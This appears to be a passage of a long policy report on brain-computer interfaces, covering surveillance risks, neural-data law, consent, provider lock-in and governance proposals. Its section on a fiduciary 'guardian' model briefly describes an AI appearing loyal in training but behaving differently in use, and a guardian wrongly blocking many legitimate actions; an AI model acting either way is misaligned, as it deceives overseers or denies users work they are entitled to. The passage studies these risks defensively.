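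Stimulating the cortex can cause pain, but only at a few sites. Laure Mazzola and colleagues reported in 2012 that about 1.4% of electrical stimulations in epilepsy patients were painful. A regime that wanted to hurt people from a distance could use an electric shock belt, which doesn't require surgery. An implant's main advantage would be the ability to punish thoughts, which would require reading them accurately first.

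Brain stimulation can change mood, but no device can write a belief into the brain. To make someone love a leader, an implant would have to detect thoughts about the leader and produce pleasure at those moments. This is conceivable, because animals and people learn from rewards, but nobody has changed a person's politics this way. People might learn to think forbidden thoughts in a form the device doesn't detect, such as pictures or private code words. The software could adapt to detect those too, and it's unclear whether people could keep evading it.

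### Who would have the implants?

Rafferty's full scenario requires cheap devices that both read and stimulate the brain, in nearly everyone. NEO, a Chinese implant for hand movement, costs at least $41,000 including surgery. At that price, implants for 1.4 billion people would cost about $57 trillion, roughly three times China's annual economic output. An infection rate of 1%, the low end of the estimate for electrodes on the brain's surface, would mean 14 million people infected. Mass production would lower the cost, but a government could hardly hide an operation on its whole population, and people would have time to resist before the implants could control them.

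Rafferty expects people to buy the devices themselves, so governments wouldn't have to force surgery on anyone. He expects governments to then demand the data from the manufacturers, as they already do with other technology companies. But most people say they don't want an implant. They are more likely to buy headsets, which read much less from the brain and can't control anyone's loyalty. Rafferty also cites a forecast that the global market for interfaces would nearly triple between 2019 and 2027. That market includes medical devices and gaming headsets, so its growth is weak evidence of how soon healthy people will have two-way implants.

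Governments also have easier ways to watch people, and those willing to detain people on weak evidence don't need brain data. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that a police system in Xinjiang, in western China, combined data from phones, cameras and checkpoints, and flagged behaviour such as using too much electricity as suspicious.

More information may not save a regime. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and even more informers, and the government still fell in 1989. This supports Caplan's view that a regime's survival depends more on the will of its leaders than on how much it knows about the public. Brain interfaces would make the biggest difference if they changed who became a leader, which might require only better scans, or if stimulation removed the wish to rebel, though devices that could do this may never work.

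### Rafferty's countermeasures

Rafferty suggests banning interfaces for non-medical use, or making them socially unacceptable. He is cautious about this, since governments often drop legal protections in a crisis. A ban in free countries could slow the development of cheap consumer devices that dictators might copy. It would do little to stop a dictatorship from developing its own, because implants, unlike nuclear weapons, don't need a rare material that other countries could withhold.

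Rafferty also considers encouraging companies to make good devices that only read the brain and don't require surgery. This would reduce the danger from stimulation, though he worries that such devices might make people want more powerful ones. It could also make it easier for a regime to screen officials, because it would need better headsets and scanners to do so.

His other two ideas are to attack implants already in use. An electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages electronics, might disable them, but it could also shut down hospitals and power grids. Small devices with short wires pick up less of a pulse than power lines do, so the implants might survive even if the grid failed. A cyberattack could be more precise, and a regime that controlled everyone through one network would give its enemies a single target. But attackers who could switch the implants off might also take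 them over.

Caplan would leave individuals free to use new technology but closely scrutinize governments that use it. This seems better targeted than a general ban. A country could let patients have implants while forbidding the state to scan its officials or critics. Dictators would ignore such a rule, but it might make free countries harder to turn into dictatorships. In the earlier model, if a dictatorship had a 0.02 chance of ending each century, cutting a free state's chance of becoming one from 0.2 to 0.05 would raise the long-run share of free states from 9% to 29%.

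## What the law protects: brain data, mental privacy and consent

Most laws written for brain interfaces are about privacy. Some create new rights for the mind, often called neurorights. Others add neural data (the information that devices record from a person's nervous system) to the list of sensitive information in an ordinary privacy law. Both kinds could help a factory worker whose employer wants to monitor their brain, but they do much less for someone who needs an implant to speak.

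### New rights for the mind

The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and his colleagues have campaigned since 2017 for human rights suited to neurotechnology. They want to protect mental privacy, personal identity and free will, and to guarantee fair access to enhancement and freedom from biased algorithms. Mental privacy is a person's control over who can learn what they think or feel. It is probably the easiest of these to enforce, because a court can order a company to delete a recording, while it's less clear what a court would order to restore someone's free will.

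The campaign had its first big success in Chile, which amended its constitution in 2021 to protect neural data, as *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content* recounts. The amendment requires science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity. It also requires lawmakers to give special protection to brain activity and the information derived from it.

In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court found that the American company Emotiv had violated a customer's constitutional rights and ordered it to delete his brain data. The customer, Guido Girardi, a doctor and former senator who had championed the amendment, had bought one of the company's EEG headsets. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) explains that he chose the free licence, which gave him no access to his own recordings. Emotiv kept users' recordings in its cloud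 even after they deleted their accounts, and its privacy policy let it share the recordings for purposes that Girardi had never specifically approved. José Muñoz, who wrote the article and had supported Girardi in a brief to the court, says no court had made such a ruling before.

The case shows that a court can protect brain data without proof that anyone has read a person's thoughts. But Girardi could have made the same complaints about a fitness tracker that stored his heart rate, so a good general privacy law might have helped him just as much. The ruling also applies only to him and Emotiv, because Chilean court decisions bind only the parties to the case.

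International measures are weaker. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. Member states must submit it to their own authorities and report on what they do, but they don't have to change their laws. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) notes that the Recommendation contains no enforceable prohibitions and says its value lies in giving countries a shared basis for reform. The Recommendation emphasises informed consent, but the article questions whether consent is enough when software makes uncertain guesses about mental states, since people may not understand or control those guesses.

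A report by the UN Secretary-General, presented to the General Assembly on 15 October 2026, calls for bans on coercive and abusive uses. The report warns that courts could use signals from a gaming headset as evidence, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026). A ban would protect suspects better than a consent form, because people in police custody can't easily refuse a brain test. But the report doesn't bind governments.

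### Neural data in American law

Alston & Bird's *Unlocking the MIND Act* lists four US states that have acted on neural data. According to Browning's *On the Same Wavelength* (2025), Colorado was the first to add neural data to the definition of sensitive information in a general privacy law.

| State and starting date | Neural data covered | Whom the law binds | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, August 2024 | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves, but only for identifying people | Organisations handling 100,000 residents' data a year, or 25,000 if they also profit from selling data | Required before use |
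| California, January 2025 | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves, but not inferences from other data | Larger businesses and those that trade heavily in data | Not required, but people can limit some uses |
| Montana, October 2025 | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves, but not physical effects such as breathing rate | Organisations offering neurotechnology to consumers, whatever their size | Required before use, and again before most sharing |
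| Connecticut, July 2026 | Brain and spinal cord only | Most businesses that handle sensitive data | Required before use |

The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, calls Connecticut's law the narrowest because it leaves out nerves beyond the brain and spinal cord. It would not cover a wristband that reads the nerve signals going to the hand. But Colorado's law may be narrower in practice, because its rule applies only when companies want to use the data to identify someone, and most companies that record brain activity want to learn what the brain is doing.

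California lets a company collect neural data unless the user objects. Even then, the user can only limit uses meant to infer their characteristics. A company could argue that working out which word someone is trying to say is not inferring their characteristics.

These laws also generally exempt medical records and clinical research. Nearly all Americans with implants that decode their intentions are in trials, so they rely on the rules for medical research, which require informed consent and an ethics review. State privacy laws matter more for the thirty or so neurotechnology products that Browning counts as available to the public. They would also matter for implants if companies sold them directly to consumers.

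A common standard may come from the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states to adopt. The ethicist Nita Farahany chairs its mental privacy committee and is leading work on a proposal, according to The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data. But Antonopoulos points out in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC has to judge each case separately and can't regulate medical devices. The FDA regulates those, mainly for safety and effectiveness.

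Three Democratic senators introduced the *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025*, or MIND Act, in September 2025. It would give the FTC a year to study neural data and recommend rules, and authorise $10 million for the work. The White House would then have up to 240 days to write rules on federal agencies' use of neurotechnology, and agencies would have another year to comply. The process could take about two years and eight months. The bill would restrict only federal agencies, and Congress would need to pass another law to restrict companies.

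PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in a Senate committee. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so unless the bill passes in the next few weeks, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The bill raises issues that the state laws mostly don't address. It warns about companies that own neurotechnology, AI systems and digital platforms at the same time. It would have the FTC consider which uses of neural data should be illegal even with consent, what should happen to the data when a company goes bankrupt, and how to encourage maintenance for implant users after a trial ends.

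### California's rule for employers

California has gone further in the workplace. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883 and three other laws on workplace technology on 30 September 2026, as Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports. AB 1883 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance of Employees*.

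The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) forbids employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect workers' neural data or recognise their emotions. It makes no exception for workers who agree. This is sensible, because someone who needs the job may feel unable to refuse a headset.

The law has several gaps. It exempts some aviation, military and space work where federal rules or contracts make surveillance reasonably necessary. The penalty is at most $500 per violation, so a firm that put headsets on 200 drivers might risk up to $100,000 in penalties if a court counted one violation per driver. It could also face other damages and legal costs. The law doesn't stop workers from choosing to get brain links to compete with one another.

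A harder clause to interpret is the one stating that the ban does not stop an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier draft describes a stricter exception, which applied only if the tool didn't use AI to infer emotions and certain other things about workers. Under the final wording, a trucking firm could argue that it may use AI headbands to detect tired drivers, even though the headbands collect neural data. That might be a good exception, because tired drivers can cause fatal crashes, but the same recordings could also help a manager decide whom to dismiss.

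### Should the law protect brain data or minds?

In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026), privacy law scholar Daniel Solove argues that protecting neural data is necessary but far from sufficient. He objects that many definitions of neural data, including Connecticut's, leave out the nerves beyond the brain and spinal cord. His larger objection is that companies can learn a great deal about people's minds without measuring any nerves.

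In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues used Facebook "likes" to predict private traits. Given one gay man and one straight man, their model correctly identified which was which 88% of the time. A cheap EEG headset has revealed much less in experiments. Someone's late-night searches may also reveal more about their state of mind than a headset could.

California's privacy law defines neural data to exclude anything inferred from non-neural information. If a company measures someone's sadness with a headset, the result may count as neural data, but it doesn't if the company infers the same sadness from their typing. Assembly Bill 1883 partly avoids this problem by banning AI that recognises workers' emotions from any source. But the committee's analysis describes webcams used to judge whether workers are paying attention, and it's unclear whether attention counts as an emotional state.

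*Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content* considers externalism, which also bears on Solove's argument. Externalists think that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and history. If they are right, a brain recording alone can't establish what someone is thinking, and a company would also need other information about the person's life. A law that protected only the recording would leave that information open to use.

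Muñoz proposes in The Transmitter that lawmakers regulate neural data by how it is used rather than where it comes from. He thinks this would protect the people who supply the data without holding back basic research, which has to deal with definitions that differ between states. The World Economic Forum (2025) had already proposed rules against harmful inferences, whatever the source of the data. Under such a rule, an insurer could not charge someone more because software guessed that they were depressed, whether the guess came from an implant, a voice recording or a shopping list. The European Union's AI Act already contains a similar rule, which bans systems that infer emotions from people's bodies or behaviour at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

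Companies' practices give some support for rules that depend on how data is used. In October 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a paper on neural data that included a study of 16 neurotechnology companies. LaCasse reports in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* that the companies collected, used and made money from data in such different ways that the OECD doubts a single set of rules would work. The OECD recommends rules that fit each product's purpose and risk, and clearer responsibilities when data passes between companies. The companies wanted to know how the law classifies their data and how rules on medical devices, AI and privacy fit together.

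Jared Genser, a lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation, drew a different lesson from the study. Almost none of the 16 companies reported contact with data protection authorities, though they did deal with medical regulators. He wants the law to treat neural data, and any inferences from it, as sensitive from the start. This would be easier to enforce than a rule about use, because a regulator can more easily find out that a company sells a headset than what the company does with the recordings.

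Recordings can also become more revealing after a company collects them. Research teams have already got more accurate text from T12's old brain recordings by improving the software. A company that finds nothing private in a recording today might find something in ten years. Rules that limit how much data companies collect and how long they keep it protect people from uses nobody has thought of yet.

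*Integrating Mental Privacy within Data Protection Laws*, which appeared before Solove's essay, also favours special rules. It argues that countries need laws written for brain data, as some have for genetic data, but don't necessarily need a new human right to mental privacy. The comparison with genetic data is helpful up to a point, because people can't choose what their genes reveal and have little control over many of their brain signals. But a person's genes stay almost the same for life, while a brain recording may reveal little about them a week later.

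Szoszkiewicz and Yuste write in *Mental privacy* that consumer devices can already infer inner language, emotion and sexual orientation from signals recorded at the scalp. This overstates what headsets can do, since decoding even silent reading took dozens of hours of recordings from one person. Their argument is stronger for implants, which can pick up words that users never meant to share, and users can't stop their brain activity the way they can stop typing.

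American courts may be another obstacle. Yaeger (2026), in an article on Minnesota's approach, lists constitutional barriers among the fundamental challenges for neural privacy laws. Rules about how data can be used could be especially vulnerable. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of records showing which drugs doctors prescribed, and the use of those records in marketing. It held that the law violated free speech because it singled out certain speakers and messages. A ban on using brain data for advertising might face the same challenge.

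Lawmakers could combine these approaches. They could limit the collection and storage of brain recordings, because the recordings may become more revealing, and also ban harmful guesses about people's minds, whatever data the guesses are based on. Solove himself accepts that neural data needs protection.

### One message and two companies

Clara, a hypothetical woman with ALS, speaks through an implant she bought. The implant sends her brain signals to a computer run by its maker, which decodes them into text. A second company's AI model reads the conversation and drafts three replies, and Clara selects one with her implant. No such product is on sale in the United States, but the parts exist. This example assumes that both companies are large enough for the state privacy laws to apply and that no medical exemption covers them.

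| Data | Who has it | Protection as neural data |
|---|---|---|
| Signals from her electrodes | Implant maker | Yes in California, Montana and Connecticut; in Colorado, only if the maker uses them to identify her |
| Words decoded from those signals | Both companies | Unclear |
| Drafts written by the model | Model company | Probably none |
| Guesses about her mood or politics, based on her words | Model company | None in California; doubtful elsewhere |

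Lawmakers don't seem to have considered the decoded words. If these count as neural data because a device produced them by measuring Clara's brain, then every email she writes with it is neural data. If they don't, the maker could delete the brain signals, keep everything she has ever said through the device, and avoid the special rules for neural data. Chile's constitution protects information that comes from brain activity, which could include her words, but Girardi's case was about recordings of brain activity.

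General privacy law still covers some of this. The states treat health information as sensitive in various ways, so Clara's signals might count as sensitive because they reveal her illness. But her taste in jokes or her doubts about her marriage might get only basic protection. The model company would learn these things without receiving a brain signal, and could use them to make its drafts more persuasive.

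The newer measures would add little for Clara. Assembly Bill 1883 would stop her employer from using an AI surveillance tool to collect her brain signals, but not from reading her work messages. The MIND Act would include voice patterns and other signs of mental state in the FTC's study, but would not yet protect them. A general ban on harmful inferences would help her most against the model company, and limits on storing neural data would help her most against the implant maker.

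A merger between the two companies could reduce Clara's protection. In Montana, the implant maker would normally need separate consent to give her neural data to another company. If one company owned both the implant and the AI model, this requirement would not apply because no other company would receive the data. The rule could therefore be easier to comply with for a company that owns both than for one that lets Clara choose her own model.

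### Consent from someone who can't refuse

Colorado and Connecticut require consent to be freely given, but Clara can't refuse to have her signals decoded without losing her voice. Her agreement shows that she wants to speak, but she may still think the company's terms are unfair. She might accept much worse terms to avoid switching implants.

European data protection law takes this problem more seriously. It doesn't treat consent as free if a person can't refuse without suffering for it. If consent were the only legal basis for using brain data, Clara might be unable to authorise her own speech decoder. The law therefore has other grounds for using sensitive data, such as medical care.

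The decoder's maker has to process Clara's signals to produce her words, so asking for her consent each time would do little to protect her. A strict limit on what else it does with the signals would protect her more. The company might also want to use her data to train products for other customers, or sell it to advertisers. Her consent to those uses means something only if she can refuse and keep the same service at the same price.

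Some users will want to consent to other uses of their recordings. People in trials often take part to help others with the same disease, and Clara might be glad for her recordings to improve the next patient's decoder. A ban on all secondary uses would take that choice away from her. But it's hard to see a similar reason to let an implant maker sell a disabled person's brain recordings to advertisers, so lawmakers could ban those sales even when the user consents.

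Clara would also have to give any new consent through the device. If the maker changed its terms, its own decoder would turn her brain signals into "I agree", and the other company's model might have drafted that reply. A decoding error could record consent she never meant to give. For such decisions, the maker could require her to confirm in another way, such as with an eye movement that an independent person checks.

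Withdrawing consent has a similar drawback. Girardi wanted Emotiv to delete his data, and he lost nothing he needed when it did. Clara's decoder was trained on her recordings, so if the company deleted the decoder too, she would at least have to train a new one. She wants the company to keep her data but use it only for her.

Levin (2023), writing about brain interfaces in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, criticises the idea that privacy means individual control. Levin argues that technology companies have taught people to see privacy as their own responsibility, and that the law reinforces this. The criticism applies to Clara because better forms and clearer explanations would help her understand her position but would not give her more power to change it.

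Privacy law could work perfectly and still leave her dependent on both companies. Even if the implant maker never sold a recording, encrypted everything and answered every request within a day, it could still triple its fees, stop repairing her implant or refuse to connect it to a different AI model. None of the four state laws would prevent this, because none of these decisions misuses her data. When Second Sight abandoned the users of its Argus II eye implant, they needed spare parts and technicians, which better privacy protection would not have given them.

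Bankruptcy involves both problems. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a court allowed it to sell its business, including millions of customers' genetic data, to a non-profit led by its co-founder. Customers could ask the company to delete their data before the sale. Clara could do the same if her implant's maker went bankrupt, but a buyer might need that data to keep her decoder working, so deleting it could leave her without a working implant.

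Strict privacy rules could even make her more dependent. A rival could build her a decoder more easily if it could train on her old signals, but the maker could refuse to share them, citing her privacy. Large companies can also spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over more customers than a start-up can. These effects are guesses, since no market in such implants exists yet, but they are a reason to consider who controls the devices and models as well as who sees the data. The European Union's ethics advisers similarly widened their focus beyond individual devices and neurodata privacy in September 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026).

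## How dependence on one provider could be limited

Engineers can make users less dependent on one provider without waiting for a new law. Clara, the hypothetical woman who speaks through an implant, sends her brain signals to a computer run by the implant's maker, where a decoder turns them into speech. If the decoder ran in her home instead, she could keep talking when her internet connection failed, and the maker could not silence her by switching off a server.

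### Where the decoder runs

The table compares three designs. It assumes that software on the user's own computer can start without contacting the maker.

| | Local decoding | Decoding in a data centre | Local decoding, optional outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The connection fails | Speech and cursor control continue | Both stop | Both continue, but drafted replies stop |
| The implant maker closes | Works until a part breaks or the decoder needs an expert | Stops when the servers go off | Same as local decoding; drafts can continue |
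| The AI model disappears | No effect | Stops if the decoder relies on that model | The user loses drafts or picks another model |
| Who sees the data | Only the user, unless they share recordings | The maker, and perhaps the data centre's owner | The AI provider sees the text the user sends it |
| Performance lost | The largest models won't fit | Little, except delays on a poor connection | Little online; same as local decoding offline |

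A brain implant can do only part of the processing itself, because its chip has little power and must not warm the surrounding tissue by more than about a degree. A nearby computer therefore usually runs the decoder.

With a good speech implant, local decoding is probably almost as accurate as decoding in a data centre. T15's home system already includes a large language model and got 99.2% of words right when he copied sentences, so a bigger model could remove at most 0.8 percentage points of error in that task. A bigger model might help more in his daily conversation, where the system made more mistakes. A headset would gain most from a data centre, because its signal is much noisier than an implant's.

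Local decoding with optional outside AI looks like the best choice for most people. Clara could talk without the outside AI and use it for a long email. But she would need to keep composing some sentences herself, or she would come to depend on the AI.

### Keeping essential functions offline

An offline mode keeps speech, movement or stimulation working without the maker's servers. T15's research team has in effect adopted one by running his decoder at home. In *8 recommendations to shape the future of our brain commons* (2026), the Open Knowledge Foundation, which campaigns for open data and technology, criticises functions that work only in the cloud.

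Working offline helps because remote decoding needs several things to work at once. Suppose a user's computer works 99.9% of the time, their connection 99.5% and the maker's servers 99.9%. If these fail independently, remote decoding works

0.999 × 0.995 × 0.999 ≈ 99.3% of the time

and is down for about 61 hours a year. Local decoding needs only the computer, so it is down for about nine.

A home computer may be less reliable than that. If it worked 99% of the time, the user would be without the decoder for about 88 hours a year. A second computer with a copy of the decoder would cut this to less than an hour, as long as the two didn't fail for the same reason.

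An offline mode has to include the tools for adjusting the device. Users of Autonomic Technologies' headache stimulator lost those tools when the company collapsed. An offline decoder also has to keep retraining itself, as T15's does. A regulator could test an offline mode by having the maker disconnect a test system for a month and measuring how well it still worked.

### Open standards and Apple's protocol

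In May 2025 Apple announced a protocol that lets a brain-computer interface connect to an iPhone, an iPad or its Vision Pro headset as an input device, much as a keyboard does. Synchron was the first implant maker to adopt it. Previously, makers had to have their implants mimic a mouse. The Apple device can also send the decoder information about what is on the screen, which helps the decoder identify what the user wants to select.

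Apple's protocol covers only the last step, from a decoded command to the screen. A user still needs the implant maker for everything before that. Apple also controls the protocol, so people who rely on it may find it harder to switch to another company's phone.

The Open Knowledge Foundation wants every layer to be open, including data formats and the software inside the device. The raw signal may be the most valuable part to open, because a rival could then run its own decoder on an implant already in someone's head. In the earlier pricing example, the maker could overcharge a user by up to $7,500 a year. If users could switch without surgery, that limit would fall to $2,500.

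The original maker would still control batteries and spare parts. It would also have less reason to help if a rival's decoder worked badly, and the two companies might blame each other. Regulators would need to be stricter about implants that stimulate the brain, since faulty software from another company could cause a seizure.

### Moving a decoder to another company

The Open Knowledge Foundation proposes a right for people to take their "trained neural profiles" with them when they switch hardware. For a speech implant, a profile might include brain recordings, the sentences that go with them, the trained decoder and the user's vocabulary.

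If a user switched to a new decoder with new electrodes, the part that recognises brain signals would probably have to learn again, but the vocabulary and corrections from the old decoder would still work. For example, an undertaker who had taught his old decoder to expect the word "hearse" wouldn't have to teach the new one.

Suppose the right to move a profile halved the $20,000 cost of training and lost function in the pricing example. Users who switched before their implant wore out would still need extra surgery, so the maker could overcharge those who stayed by up to $6,250 a year, down from $7,500. When the implant wore out and they needed surgery anyway, the limit would fall from $2,500 to $1,250. The right would therefore help most when people were replacing their implants.

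Brain foundation models could make switching providers easier. In *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) say these models bring the approach behind large language and image models to neuroscience. Developers train one model on recordings from many people, then adapt it to a new user or task with little extra data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the example of BrainWave, which learned from more than 40,000 hours of recordings.

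But a user's personal decoder might then be a small adjustment to a huge model that the company owned. The adjustment would be useless without the model, and the company could reasonably object to handing over the model, which it had built from thousands of other people's data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that these models cost so much to develop that users could come to depend on a few early companies.

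A right to export data also creates a security risk. Someone could pose as the user and request their raw brain recordings, so the maker would need a reliable way to check who was asking.

### Choosing the AI provider

Users could also have a right to choose which AI system drafts their replies. Offering this choice is technically easy when the decoder produces text. The Open Knowledge Foundation argues that competition law and rules requiring different companies' products to work together (interoperability) have often prevented harm better than laws written for one technology.

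A right to choose between AI systems could limit dependence on one provider, and competition law has already given people a similar choice. In 2009 Microsoft agreed with the European Commission to offer Windows users a choice of web browsers. A later Windows update left out the screen offering this choice, which was missing for 14 months, and in 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million. If people had a right to choose their AI system, someone would also need to check that they were still being offered the choice.

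An equal-access rule could stop an implant maker from favouring its own AI system by requiring it to offer every approved system the same data at the same speed and price. This would protect users from one company's terms more than from mistakes that different companies' models share.

### Paying for repairs and removal

The European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of NeuroTechnologies* (2025) calls for lifelong continuity of care for people with neural prostheses. RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a report on interfaces for healthy people in November 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation* (2026) lists accountability over a device's whole life among the gaps in current regulation. The report also found that no interface on sale has been shown to give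 healthy people abilities beyond the normal human range in everyday conditions, so regulators still have time to close the gap before such products arrive.

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki already asks sponsors and researchers to arrange continued access for trial participants who still need a treatment that the trial found beneficial. This could exclude people like the BROADEN participants who wanted to keep their implants for depression, because the trial as a whole found no significant benefit. A better rule would consider how each participant responded to the treatment.

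Someone also has to pay. Suppose a maker has a 5% chance of failing each year, and looking after an abandoned user costs $60,000. The chance that the maker fails during a device's eight-year life is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

A fund shared by many makers would need about $20,000 per user, while a maker that had to guarantee the full cost alone would need to set aside $60,000. But in a shared fund, careful makers would subsidise reckless ones, and the money could run out if several makers failed in the same recession.

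Money wouldn't help if nobody could make the parts. Implant makers could be required to deposit their software, designs and some spare components with an independent body, which would release them if the company closed. The Open Knowledge Foundation wants people to have a right to know how their devices are made so that they can repair them, with exceptions to trade secret law if necessary. Even then, another manufacturer might not want to restart production for a group as small as the roughly 350 people who used Second Sight's eye implant.

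The European Brain Council is also preparing a voluntary Seal of Responsible Neurotechnologies. The International Brain Initiative's *EBC introduces the Seal of Responsible Neurotechnologies* describes a closed pilot in which selected organisations will test the criteria. A seal could help patients compare makers, but a maker that goes bankrupt can't keep a promise of lifelong support. Requiring makers to show that they had already set aside money for that support would be more useful.

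### Separating implant makers from AI companies

Governments could forbid any one company from owning both brain implants and the AI systems connected to them. There are precedents in other industries. In 1984 the American telephone company AT&T gave up its local networks to settle a competition case, partly because it could use them to disadvantage rival long-distance companies.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards an EU Neurotechnology Strategy* predicts that major technology companies will move further into brain-related interfaces and data. Separating implant makers from AI companies would remove the makers' main reason to favour one AI system. To be effective, the separation would have to apply to owners as well as companies, because Neuralink and xAI were founded as separate businesses but Musk controls both. It would also have to cover exclusive contracts, since an independent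 implant maker could still agree to connect its users to only one model.

The biggest drawback of banning AI companies from investing in brain-interface companies might be the loss of funding. OpenAI helped to fund Merge Labs, and without such deals young companies could run short of money and be more likely to abandon their users. Requiring equal access for rival AI systems would give users much of the same protection without cutting off that funding, so it seems sensible to try that first. A ban would make more sense if owners kept finding ways around the access rule.

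Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a data trust, an independent body with a legal duty to users, hold users' brain recordings. The company could use the recordings only on terms that served the users' interests. If the company failed, the recordings would not have to go to whoever bought its assets. The trust would need its own funding and technical staff.

### The European infrastructure approach

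The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), which advises the European Commission, wants regulators to look at all the parts of "neuro-AI infrastructures" together. Its September 2026 statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, uses this term for the devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services, business practices and institutions that companies use to turn neural data into AI products.

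The EGE argues that protecting each person's data is too narrow a goal. A system that combines AI with a brain interface could infer a person's mental states, adapt to that person and influence them through continuous feedback. Political and economic choices also determine who builds the system and whom it serves. The EGE accepts that many of these capabilities are unevenly developed, and wants rules proportionate to what exists now and what could plausibly follow.

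In Clara's case, a regulator using this approach would check whether each company handled her data lawfully and how much power the companies had over her together. If the implant maker, the data centre and the model provider had exclusive contracts with one another, she could be trapped even if each company obeyed privacy law.

ERA Portal Austria lists the EGE's five recommendations:

- Strengthen EU data protection for neural data and for inferences drawn from it.
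- Develop brain foundation models and related infrastructure responsibly.
- Protect people from disproportionate control when others use such data in important decisions about them.
- Build public-interest capacity in Europe to govern these systems.
- Review whether existing EU laws are adequate.

The legal review may be the most useful for people like Clara, because medical device law, the AI Act, data protection and competition law each deal with a different part of her situation. But the EGE can only advise, and none of the five is specifically about repairing implants or helping users switch providers, so the review would need to cover those problems explicitly.

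The EGE also discusses public-interest infrastructure and Europe's technological independence. A publicly funded decoder could give users an alternative if a company failed. If everyone used one government-run system, though, they would still depend on a central AI network. Letting several hospitals and universities run their own copies would reduce that danger.

The Open Knowledge Foundation is more sceptical of new rules for neurotechnology, because industry lobbyists can shape them and companies can make similar guesses about people from other data. For lock-in, the EGE's review could find the gaps, and governments could then close many of them with ordinary competition and consumer law.

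### An AI system with a duty to its user

*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (Bhattacharjee et al., 2025) proposes building three fiduciary duties to the user into brain foundation models themselves. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must act in another person's interests. Loyalty means putting the user's welfare before profit and disclosing conflicts of interest. Care means testing and monitoring the system and supporting the user's ability to make decisions. Confidentiality means exposing as little brain data as possible and sharing it only with informed consent.

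Their design would work roughly as follows:

1. Developers turn the duties into specific rules, such as never sharing brain data without consent.
2. The main model decodes the brain signal and proposes an action or a transfer of data.
3. A separate "guardian" model compares the proposal with the rules and lets it through, blocks it or redirects it.
4. A sandbox, a restricted computing environment, limits what the main model can reach, so that it can't send data out by itself. The restrictions also cover the hardware, because a compromised chip could copy data or alter results.

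Experts in ethics, medicine and law would train the guardian by grading its decisions in simulated situations. It could also learn from examples of how doctors and lawyers handle sensitive information. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept that a model might learn to look loyal during training and behave differently in use, so they add several checks. Testers would try to trick the guardian, and mathematical proofs could confirm that it can't break the most important rules. Independent review boards would examine how it behaves with real users.

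Continuous monitoring would look for gradual changes. For example, as electrodes wear out, a model might fill in the missing signals to keep performance up. This would help the user at first, but eventually the model could output movements the user didn't intend. Measuring only how smoothly the arm or cursor moved would miss this, so the monitor would also have to compare the model's predictions with what the user went on to do or confirm.

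Bhattacharjee and colleagues apply the design to a paralysed person using a robotic arm. The model might detect preparation for a movement before the person was aware of wanting to move. The guardian would let the model make the arm more responsive, but not start the movement until a conscious intention appeared. With such a guardian, Nancy Smith's piano would not have played before she consciously intended it to. However, researchers have no agreed way to tell from brain signals exactly when an intention becomes conscious.

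The guardian could also block too many good actions. Suppose the main model proposes 10,000 actions a day, and 10 of them are against the user's interests. A guardian that catches 90% of bad actions and wrongly blocks 1% of good ones would stop 9 bad actions and about 100 good ones. That might be acceptable for data transfers, which can wait for the user to confirm them, but it would be infuriating for someone trying to talk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest letting users overrule the system.

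The company that makes the main model would probably supply the guardian too, which is the guardian's main weakness as a limit on dependence. The company could then change both overnight in the same update. An independent guardian would be safer, but the user would then rely on one more company.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore want the law to reinforce the design. Their model clause would make any business that handles neural data a fiduciary for that data, and require it to explain important decisions its AI makes. The fiduciary duty would forbid the maker of Clara's device from selling her recordings against her interests. Like the privacy laws, the clause wouldn't clearly stop the maker from tripling its fees or ending repairs. Lawmakers could add a duty to support the device and help users leave.

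The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a broader objection to information fiduciaries in 2019. They argued that a company can't be loyal to its users if its business depends on exploiting them and its directors also owe duties to shareholders. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that makers could become public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a wider purpose. That would give directors more freedom to protect users, but they might still not do so when money was short.

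### Language models as mediators

*Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator* (Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov, 2026) proposes a larger role for language models, placing one between a person's brain signals and everyone else. The model could explain the signals to a doctor, speak for the user in their own style, or adapt a lesson when their attention faded. It would combine the signals with information such as the user's medical history and past writing.

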